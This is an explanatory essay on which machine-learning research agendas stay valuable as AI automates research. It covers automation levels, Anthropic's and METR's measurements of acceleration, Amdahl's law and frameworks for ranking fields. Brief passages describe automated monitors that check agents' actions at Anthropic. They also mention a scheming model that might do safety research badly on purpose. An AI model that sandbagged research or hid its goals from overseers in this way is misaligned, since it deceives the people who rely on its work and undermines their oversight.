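# Which research directions stay valuable as AI automates empirical machine-learning research

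## What it means for a research direction to stay valuable

Empirical machine-learning research advances by training or running models and measuring what they do, rather than by proof or conceptual argument. It produced the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, and those models now do parts of the research by writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. This is a problem for anyone committing to a research agenda, meaning a set of connected questions and methods for answering them that a person or group pursues over years. A student might choose a sensible topic at the start of a five-year doctorate and find by the end that AI can do the work overnight.

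In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel describes asking a preview of Google's Gemini Flash 3 to set up and launch some experiments. The model took fifteen minutes and cost him less than a dollar. He estimated that the job would have taken him or a student a day or two. He also recalls a junior researcher who had decided, years earlier, that everyone around him was smarter and that he would get very good at running experiments quickly, a strategy that made him very successful. Experiments are as useful as they ever were, but the skill of running them by hand has lost most of its market value, so anyone judging a research agenda has to say which of these two kinds of value they mean.

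### The stages of a project

A small project might start with a student who suspects that removing duplicate passages from the training text makes a language model better at arithmetic. She first has to decide whether the idea is worth a month of her time. Then she designs the experiment, choosing which models and how much text to use, what to compare against, and what outcome would prove her wrong. She writes the code, runs it on rented processors, and works out what the results mean, including whether the model improved because the duplicates were gone or only because she trained it on less text.

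Those stages roughly follow the description in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, based on interviews with eight researchers and engineers. The interviewees' forecasts are now out of date, but their description of the work is still accurate.

To automate the choice of question, a system would have to propose candidates, rank them and decide which ones get computing time. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of this stage, although it takes little dedicated time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. The systems were given both the ideas and the benchmarks, so the experiment tested something narrower than research taste, the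 ability to pick questions and next steps that turn out to be worth pursuing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a roadmap of the field, concludes that systems are improving faster at execution than at judging what to execute.

Design is automated when a system turns the question into a plan. In MLR-Copilot, a 2024 research system, one agent read a published paper and wrote a hypothesis and an experiment plan, while another adapted the paper's code and ran it. Starting from a published paper removes much of the design work. Coding is automated when a system turns a plain-language description into a working program. Two of Owen's interviewees expected this within five years, and the other six were more cautious. Raffel was doing it less than two years later, at least for small experiments.

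Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a script. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that takes each project through a feasibility check, tuning, the main experiments and then ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. Each experiment can last at most an hour. Large training runs, by contrast, fail in odd ways, and the people who watch them rely on rules of thumb and improvised fixes. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems help with these runs.

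The remaining stage is interpreting and checking. A system that automated it would decide whether its own claim holds, and outsiders would need some reason to trust the decision. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, list problems that a machine-written paper can contain: a weak baseline, a run nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or one lucky result picked from many attempts. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that a reader would need to repeat a run. Only 38% had any reported method of checking that a finding was new, though this figure is rougher because the survey's coders agreed less often on novelty. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for people who work with such systems, acknowledges that high certainty still requires the researcher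 to review the work rigorously. Chan and colleagues expect human effort to shift towards this kind of verification.

The stages form a loop, because a bug or a strange number sends the researcher back to form a new hypothesis, sometimes several times a day. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructed the history of MLR-Copilot and reports that its creators still listed returning from implementation to ideas as an open challenge. For a related reason, one of Owen's interviewees doubted that researchers gain much by handing over the coding. In work nobody has done before, the interviewee argued, researchers can later find out what went wrong because they wrote the program and saw every decision in it. This objection is weaker when the system that wrote the code also interprets the results.

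Owen takes a point from economics: automation applies to individual tasks, and an occupation can survive when many of its tasks are automated. The same is true of research agendas. Asking whether AI will "automate interpretability" or "automate optimisation" is useful only if one specifies which stages would be automated and how much of the agenda's value depended on people doing them.

### Three questions in one

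People who ask whether a research direction will stay valuable may mean whether the problem will still matter, whether a person's work on it will still add anything, or whether it helps to have the answer before AI could supply it. These questions can have different answers for the same direction.

Research problems sometimes stop mattering. Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, recalls researchers who spent whole careers at top universities designing, by hand, the visual features that image classifiers should look for. Then larger models with more data learned the features for themselves. Classifying images mattered as much as before, but deciding which features to hand-design no longer did. Putera, in *Mo Putera's Shortform*, reposts an oral history in which one speaker says that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made many categories of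 natural-language processing "no longer interesting — or no longer practical — for academics". Only work that is no longer interesting has a problem that stopped mattering. Work that is no longer practical may address a problem that still matters but that academics can no longer help solve.

Hyperparameter tuning is a clear example of a problem that still matters after human effort on it is no longer worthwhile. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training starts, such as the number of layers in the model or how much each training step adjusts it. Bad settings waste computing time, and each new model needs good ones. In 2024, Owen already gave tuning as a standard example of AutoML, software that carries out well-defined steps of machine learning with no person involved. Ding and colleagues observe that AutoML's task was easy because its search spaces were limited and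 a computer could check whether it had succeeded.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine tuning methods on autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, a language model repeatedly edits the training code of a second, much smaller one (about 50 million parameters). The researchers automatically extracted 14 settings from the code, gave each method 24 hours of training on one processor in five-minute trials, and repeated everything three times. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, so lower is better.

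| Method | What proposes the next trial | Best score (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Karpathy's default settings | about 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings | Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | Chance | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | Classical algorithm | 0.9785 |
| Agent free to edit the training code | Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | Classical algorithm | 0.9768 |
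| Centaur | CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

CMA-ES and TPE don't use a language model. Each keeps a statistical summary of which settings have worked so far and updates it as trials finish. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives the CMA-ES summary to a language model, which can override the CMA-ES suggestion and nearly always does. The gap between TPE and the code-editing agent is smaller than the variation between repeat runs, so their ranking is weak evidence of which is better. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.6 did.

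After the starting point, no person chose a configuration in any of these searches. The comparison didn't include a human expert tuning for the same 24 hours, so it can't show directly that one would lose. It does show the score that a search can reach in a day on one processor, and when so little computing time is enough to reach that score, a person's hours would add very little.

Ferreira and colleagues still set the range for each of the 14 settings, and they invented Centaur. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) also contributes a way to choose settings, by giving an agent a statistical model that estimates how well untried settings will do and how uncertain each estimate is. So people have moved from choosing the settings to building the systems that choose them, and their role may shift again.

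Whether an early answer helps is a separate question. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) imagines a student of cancer-diagnosis algorithms who hears that AI will cure cancer in N years. Isola replies that many lives would be lost in N years, and that the wait could turn out to be 10N years. Sohl-Dickstein worries about a student who spends two years on something that would have taken three days if she had started two years later. Both can be right about different projects. Better diagnosis helps patients every year that doctors have it, but a result that nobody will use before the third year is just as useful if it arrives then.

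### Who is asking

Much of a project's value to a doctoral student is what she can do when it ends. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, Hogg (2026) argues on ethical grounds that a supervisor should give a graduate student work because the student will benefit, never merely because the work needs doing. The argument also applies to machine learning. A project that a machine would finish faster can still be the right one for somebody learning to judge results. The reverse also happens, as with Raffel's colleague, whose speciality would be poor training for a student now. Isola, who wrote his essay to reassure anxious students, holds that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always did and that the world will still need experts. Whether he is right depends partly on whether AI replaces researchers or amplifies them, the choice that Arvind Narayanan of Princeton presented to a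 machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), a reply to Hogg, attributes much of the alarm to treating research and paper-writing as the same thing. That may be right, but students also need jobs. Hiring committees rely heavily on publication counts, as Hogg concedes, and a student can't opt out of that on their own.

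A funder who pays for results on society's behalf should care whether a result would have been found anyway and in what order results arrive, but not who produces them. Order matters, according to Chan and colleagues, because automated research might produce an offensive capability before the defence against it. The essay *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* similarly argues that as building gets easier, the hard decision is what to build first. Funders also pay to train the next generation of researchers, often without listing it as a separate expense. In *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, Dnevnik.hr's Croatian account of *Nature*'s interviews with more than forty researchers, Claus Wilke of the University of Texas says that if laboratories stop hiring beginners, they might get more research per dollar for a while, followed by a collapse in the supply of trained scientists.

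An AI company wants results for itself, ahead of its rivals. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the leading companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and that competition pushes them to automate as fast as they can. A company may therefore find that people no longer add much to an agenda while a university group, with older models and a fraction of the computing power, still finds plenty to do. The value of a result also differs between them. If a new method halves the cost of training a model, a company that finds it three months before its competitors gains a great deal. A public funder gains little from the same method if the company was about to publish it anyway, and the student who did the work gains whatever she can use on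 the next problem.

### Two fields and three agendas

Safety research and continual learning are the two fields most often named as places where human work will last. Safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend), human oversight of AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). In continual learning, a deployed model makes lasting improvements from experience without losing earlier abilities. This differs from in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

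Researchers define "AI research" differently. Toner and colleagues count only work that makes AI systems more capable, while Chan and colleagues include safety and security research, so a claim that AI research is becoming automated may or may not cover safety.

Three very different research agendas illustrate these distinctions. One aims to reach the same performance with less computing power, through better data, training algorithms or settings. The autoresearch contest is a small-scale version of this work. A trial takes minutes and returns a number, but testing whether a trick that works on a tiny model also works on a huge one takes far more computing power.

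Another is defining what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour. An interpretability researcher may claim that a model refused a request because a particular pattern of internal activity stood for "danger". It is not obvious what would make that claim true. Perhaps the explanation should predict how the model responds to new requests, or perhaps suppressing the pattern should stop the refusal, and an explanation could pass one test but fail the other. Experiments help, but part of the work is conceptual, and there is no score to optimise until somebody has argued successfully for one. Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a claim, with formal proof at the top, then tests that a computer can run, then human judgment and a model's own opinion. Research on this question has to start with methods near the bottom of that ranking, and its purpose is to let other research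 start with methods higher up.

The last is testing agents that learn on the job over months. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps, such as one that handles a company's invoices. If it learns from each week's work, testers need to check in month four whether it has improved, whether it can still do what it could in month one, and whether it still respects the limits its owners set. The code for such a test may take an afternoon to write, but four months of real use can't be sped up, and simulated use may not match the real job. The model may also be obsolete before the test ends. *Empirical software research in the age of AI* reports a 2026 talk in which Emerson Murphy-Hill of Microsoft suggested partly addressing this problem by designing studies that update themselves as new tools appear.

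## How much machine-learning research AI systems do now

To choose among agendas like these three, it helps to know how much of each one AI can already do. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the strongest models and use them in their own research, but it describes each company as a whole rather than individual agendas. Some measures track how much of the work AI does, others track how quickly a company's models improve, and a few assess the quality of a piece of automated research. An agenda could score high on one of these measures and low on another.

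### The automation scale and Anthropic's index

Epoch AI's automation scale rates a task from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. AL1 and AL2 cover smaller contributions than AL3. The important boundary at present is between AL3 and AL4. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, an AI at AL3 collaborates with people and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

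Take the student who suspects that removing duplicate passages improves a model's arithmetic. If she tells the system which script to write, reads the script and asks for changes before each run, the task is at about AL3. If she describes the question in a paragraph and checks the results occasionally, it's at AL4. At AL5, the system would have to notice the problem itself, decide what work to do, test a solution and deploy it without her.

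In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the scale to its own research. It built a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, from internal work records, including Slack messages. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds was at AL3, with a person still directing closely.

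Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Claude might rate Claude's work too generously, or might take an agent's confident summary of its own work at face value. The records may also be lopsided, because an agent logs nearly everything it does, while a researcher who drops a bad idea leaves no trace of that decision, even if it saved a week of coding. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor figures like these.

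The measured rise in automation is more believable than the measured level. If Anthropic rated February's records in the same way as August's, its models weren't simply attributing all work to Claude, because they put less than 1% of February's work at AL4. Part of the rise could still come from people becoming more willing to hand over tasks. Company rules also affect the ratings, since a company that requires a person to approve every change will never record any work at AL5, however good its models are.

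A company-wide share is also a poor guide to any one research agenda. A figure of about 26% could mean that Claude leads the coding in every project, which would change every researcher's job but eliminate none. It could also mean that Claude leads nearly all the work in a quarter of the projects and very little in the others. A student deciding what to work on would draw opposite lessons from these two cases.

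### Whether the research goes faster

An AI can lead a task without finishing it sooner or producing useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as a few years earlier. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate what this figure implies about research. Assuming that new lines of code were as good and as verbose as old ones, and making standard economic assumptions, he found that every model he tried implied coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

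METR (2026) found a similar gap between activity and value when it surveyed people about their use of AI tools. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. That is roughly what one would expect if AI mostly helps people do things that weren't worth doing by hand. METR also gave tentative reasons to suspect that people overestimate even these gains.

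The most detailed outside study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the journalists Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that AI companies have given it access to models and credit for using them.

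Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access instead of a release date.

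That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. The unreleased models raise the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The benchmarks make some acceleration likely, but its size is very uncertain.

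METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training models, hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes, and one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

If these estimates are right, the speed-up factor (how many times faster a field advances with AI than it would without) is less than two. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, which makes the speed-up factor 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This figure rests on an uncertain guess, but it is a better starting point than 2 for judging AI's effect on research, because the doubling also includes Anthropic's gains from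 hiring and other sources.

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The interviews are more informative about what has changed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

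Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but not what they covered. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

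In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI hadn't yet made its research twice as fast. METR saw the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

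For a single research agenda, the restriction to well-specified tasks matters more than the exact speedup. A company that has doubled its pace on such tasks is probably also getting faster at reducing the computing power a model needs, because every trial in that work returns a score. The assessment offers much less evidence about whether the company is getting faster at defining what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour, because that work has no agreed score yet.

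### Whether the results hold up

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone. OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

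The intervention rate covers only successful tasks. For example, if agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, and people stepped in on more than half of those 60, the agents finished fewer than 30 alone. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to an hour spent rescuing the run. Researchers whose agenda breaks down into well-defined tasks of a few hours should expect to hand over a lot of work but still supervise it. The claim is much less informative about an agenda whose tasks nobody has defined yet.

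Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers behind the original projects then judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

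Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so rejection alone doesn't show that a machine wrote a paper. Both companies have since released newer models. The study is useful because the same agents, on the same projects, could do the engineering but didn't produce research that experts would accept. A company that counted only the engineering would have rated those projects as highly automated. The study suggests that researchers with similar agendas can no longer count on being needed for their programming, but that in mid-2026 they were still needed to decide what the experiments should establish.

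### Rating an agenda task by task

Epoch AI proposes tracking automation task by task. A researcher can do this for a single agenda by listing her tasks and giving each one a level. For the duplicate-removal project, the student might rate writing the filtering code, launching the runs and plotting the results at AL4. She might rate designing the comparison at AL3, because the system suggested training a third model on unfiltered text as small as the filtered text, but she had to correct the details. If she chose the question herself after talking to a colleague, that task is at AL0. Six months later, she can rate the same tasks again to see which levels have changed.

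The ratings are more useful kept separate than averaged, with a note beside each on what would go wrong if the task were done badly. If they were averaged, a list with ten coding tasks and one entry for choosing the question would look almost fully automated as soon as the coding was automated. Weighting each task by the hours it takes wouldn't fix this, because choosing a question takes so little time.

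Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers, and argue that no single one is enough. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and omit parts of research such as generating and ranking ideas. Several of their metrics, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital, only make sense for a large organisation. A record of how researchers spend their time would work for a group of any size, though it takes more effort to collect than a count of staff. If the student's coding fell from twenty hours a week to two while her checking rose from four hours to fifteen, the automation levels would show the coding moving to AL4, but only the time record would show that she now spends most of her week checking.

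Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at defects in AI-generated work alongside the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. A rise in both would be cause for concern. The same comparison is useful within a single project. People can probably leave an AL4 task alone if its error rate is falling, but if nobody has counted its errors, the task may only look automated.

### Amdahl's law and the stages left slow

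The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude generated more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the original time goes to stages that become *s* times faster, and that the remaining stages take as long as before. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the speed-up is

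1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of the work runs 10 times faster and 20% is unchanged, the whole job runs about 3.6 times faster, or 1/(0.2 + 0.08). Even if the 80% took no time, the whole job would run only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. The table shows the same calculation for a project that used to take 100 hours.

| What changes | Hours in the automated stages | Hours in the other stages | Total hours | Speed-up of the whole |
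|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Automated stages run 10 times faster | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Automated stages run 20 times faster | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Automated stages 10 times faster, other stages 2 times faster | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5.6 |
| All stages run 10 times faster | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Once the automated stages run 10 times faster, the slow stages take 20 of the remaining 28 hours, or 71%. Doubling the speed of the slow stages would then save ten hours, compared with four for doubling the speed of the automated stages again.

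Without automation, a researcher who works 1,000 hours a year finishes ten projects, or eleven if she is skilled enough to do the slow stages in half the time. With automation, she finishes about 36 projects in the same hours, or about 56 with that skill. The skill now adds about twenty projects a year instead of one, which is why human effort gains value in the stages that automation leaves slow.

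The law may also help explain how Anthropic's employees could feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improved only twice as fast. Suppose people's own work took 55% of the time between one advance and the next, and they spent the rest waiting for training runs and other things they couldn't speed up. Doing their own work 12 times faster would then double the overall pace. The 55% is assumed rather than measured, and a simpler possibility is that employees overstated their productivity in the polls.

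The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but researchers who can try an idea in an hour try more ideas, as METR's interviewee described. Somebody has to interpret the results of those extra experiments, so shortening the fast stages can lengthen the slow ones. The estimate of 56 projects a year also assumes that the researcher has 56 questions worth asking.

A stage can also be slow for reasons that more human effort won't change. Testing agents that learn on the job, for example, takes months of real use. Extra effort is valuable before the test begins, because if researchers discover in month four that they chose a bad measurement, they have to start again. In the efficiency agenda, the slow part may be waiting for a run on a large model, and a person adds most by choosing which method to test in that run. But a good argument could shorten the delay in defining what counts as a correct explanation.

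This holds only while the slow stages stay slow. If they also become 10 times faster, the project takes ten hours and they again make up a fifth of the total. Anthropic has already automated part of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, which is a different task from judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But a researcher who moves into checking because it is slow today is still betting on how long it will stay slow.

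## Estimating which fields will be automated first

Nobody has a reliable way to predict how long a slow stage of research will stay slow. It is easier to estimate the order in which fields will be automated. One way is to identify what the work AI already does has in common, and then which fields have the most work of that kind.

### What makes a field easy to automate

Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares ten fields of AI research on seven properties, most of which would apply to any science.

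Short tasks are easier to automate than long ones. Wehner considers the smallest pieces into which researchers can usefully divide their work, and expects AI to take over the shorter pieces earlier. For example, testing whether a model will explain how to make a poison takes minutes, but working out what it means for a model to have a goal is harder to divide into short tasks.

Routine engineering is easier to automate than work that depends on new ideas. In 2024, all eight people Owen interviewed expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on tasks like coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. A field is also easier to automate when it has plenty of data, because developers can train models on its papers and published code, and a young field has less of both.

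Feedback quality is how cheaply, quickly and reliably one can tell whether a piece of research succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that good feedback helps automation in two ways. Developers can train a system directly on the feedback. Even if they don't, they can try something, see whether it worked and try again.

A field will also speed up more if it is short of labour than if it is short of computing power. AI can supply thousands of extra workers, but if researchers already wait weeks for processors, the AI workers will have to wait too. Wehner concedes that the AI workers might shorten the wait a little by designing better experiments. Commercial incentive also matters, because companies put staff, money and computing time into automating the work they care about most.

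Wehner's remaining property is specific to AI. A scheming model, one that appears to cooperate while hiding its own goals, might do research badly on purpose. He expects this to hold back safety research far more than research on making models more capable.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), a planning note for a team that does and funds alignment research, lists similar properties and adds two more: whether the task is already well specified, and how many areas of knowledge it combines. Deciding how far to trust a new model, for example, takes technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge.

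Africa observes that these properties tend to occur together. For instance, routine tasks are often short, and people have usually published many examples of them. A field that does well on five properties may therefore have one underlying advantage rather than five separate ones.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by the quality of its feedback, which varies widely between fields. In "number-go-up" research, a precise measurement shows whether the work succeeded. "Normal science" relies on experiments that people have to interpret. In conceptual research, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

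Autoresearch, the program used in Ferreira and colleagues' tuning contest, is a clear example of research that aims to improve a measurable score. Karpathy (2026) explains in his project notes that the agent keeps a change to the training code only if the score improves, and that the owner reads the log in the morning.

Karpathy had spent months tuning his training setup by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he then left an agent working on it overnight, and it found adjustments he had missed. Some of them affected one another, which makes them hard for a person to find one at a time. Over two days, in a separate run described in *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and it trained 11% faster.

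*Auto-research*, a blog post by adlrocha, goes through the log of another session, in which an agent improved the score by 2.82% in ten and a half hours. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The agent also noticed that one component had no regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, although skilled researchers had maintained the code for months without fixing this.

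Such results were possible because each trial took little compute and improvements on the small model carried over to the larger one. Karpathy claims that a swarm of agents can work on any measurement that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient stand-in, such as the score of a smaller network. How well this works with a stand-in depends heavily on how closely it tracks the original measurement. An 11% gain on a somewhat larger model is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same changes would help a model thousands of times the size. Karpathy acknowledges that the work is "a lot more complex at scale", since his whole training program was 630 lines long and those of the leading companies are vastly longer, but he regards the remaining work as engineering.

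Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. Ferreira and colleagues' contest gives the critics some support, since a classical algorithm did about as well as an agent that was free to edit the code, but both approaches automate the tuning.

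Karpathy advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measurement exists. He doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to other kinds of work: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

Normal science is softer in this sense. One of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment in which researchers trained language models on insecure code and the models became badly behaved more generally. No score shows whether that result is interesting or what explains it, but a researcher with a possible explanation can predict what else should happen if it is right, then test that prediction. Carlsmith thinks people have judged this sort of work fairly well, and credits both repeated contact with experimental data and the use of formal methods such as mathematics. Progress is harder where researchers lack these. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to a living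 brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

By that standard, experiments on AI models are unusually convenient, because researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them and rerun the test at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects experimental alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, and harder to evaluate than research that aims to raise a metric.

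Conceptual research has neither advantage. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, and in alignment they include defining agency and identifying ways an AI system could become dangerous. Events may eventually show whether a forecast was right, but too late for the person who has to judge it now. People have made some progress in these fields but have disagreed for a very long time without settling much.

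The classification depends on how people can check the work, not on how clever or abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. A topic can also change category. People could once only argue about whether AI systems would deceive their developers, but as models became more capable, researchers began to test some of those arguments.

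Mathematics has since provided a test of this way of thinking. In March 2026 Africa estimated that well-defined mathematical and theoretical work might be automated six to twelve months after empirical machine learning. At that time the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier by September. One apparent gap had closed in about half a year. This fits Carlsmith's scheme, which groups mathematics with normal science because people have strong ways of checking it, so being abstract doesn't protect work from automation if somebody can check the answer.

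Africa thinks the main bottleneck in alignment is turning a vague worry into a precise question, which FrontierMath doesn't test. He expected AI to roughly double the pace of that work, with no larger jump for 18 months, but admitted that he had very little quantitative evidence.

Carlsmith isn't certain that conceptual research will be automated last. He finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and philosophers don't have to wait for experiments to finish. AI might produce good arguments quite early, while people still struggle to tell which ones are good. In that case, people who write arguments would lose much of their advantage sooner than people who can judge them.

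Of the three example agendas, reducing the computing power a model needs mostly belongs to the first kind. Testing agents that learn on the job is normal science, but the experiments are very slow. Defining what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour is conceptual for now, though an agreed definition would turn much of the later work into normal science.

### Scoring ten fields

Wehner tries to predict the order in which ten fields will reach a speed-up factor of ten, meaning that with AI they make ten years' progress in one. He scores each field from 1 to 10 on each property, where a higher score means that the property makes the field easier to speed up. He then takes a weighted average of the field's scores. The calculation for the field of interpretability is as follows.

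| Property | Weight | Interpretability's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.84 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 0.98 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.88 | 9.70 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 19.70 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
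| Total | 8.6 | | 47.6 |

The result is 47.6/8.6, or 5.53. The property about computing power accounts for more than 40% of the total. Interpretability researchers can do a lot with modest hardware, so extra workers would help them.

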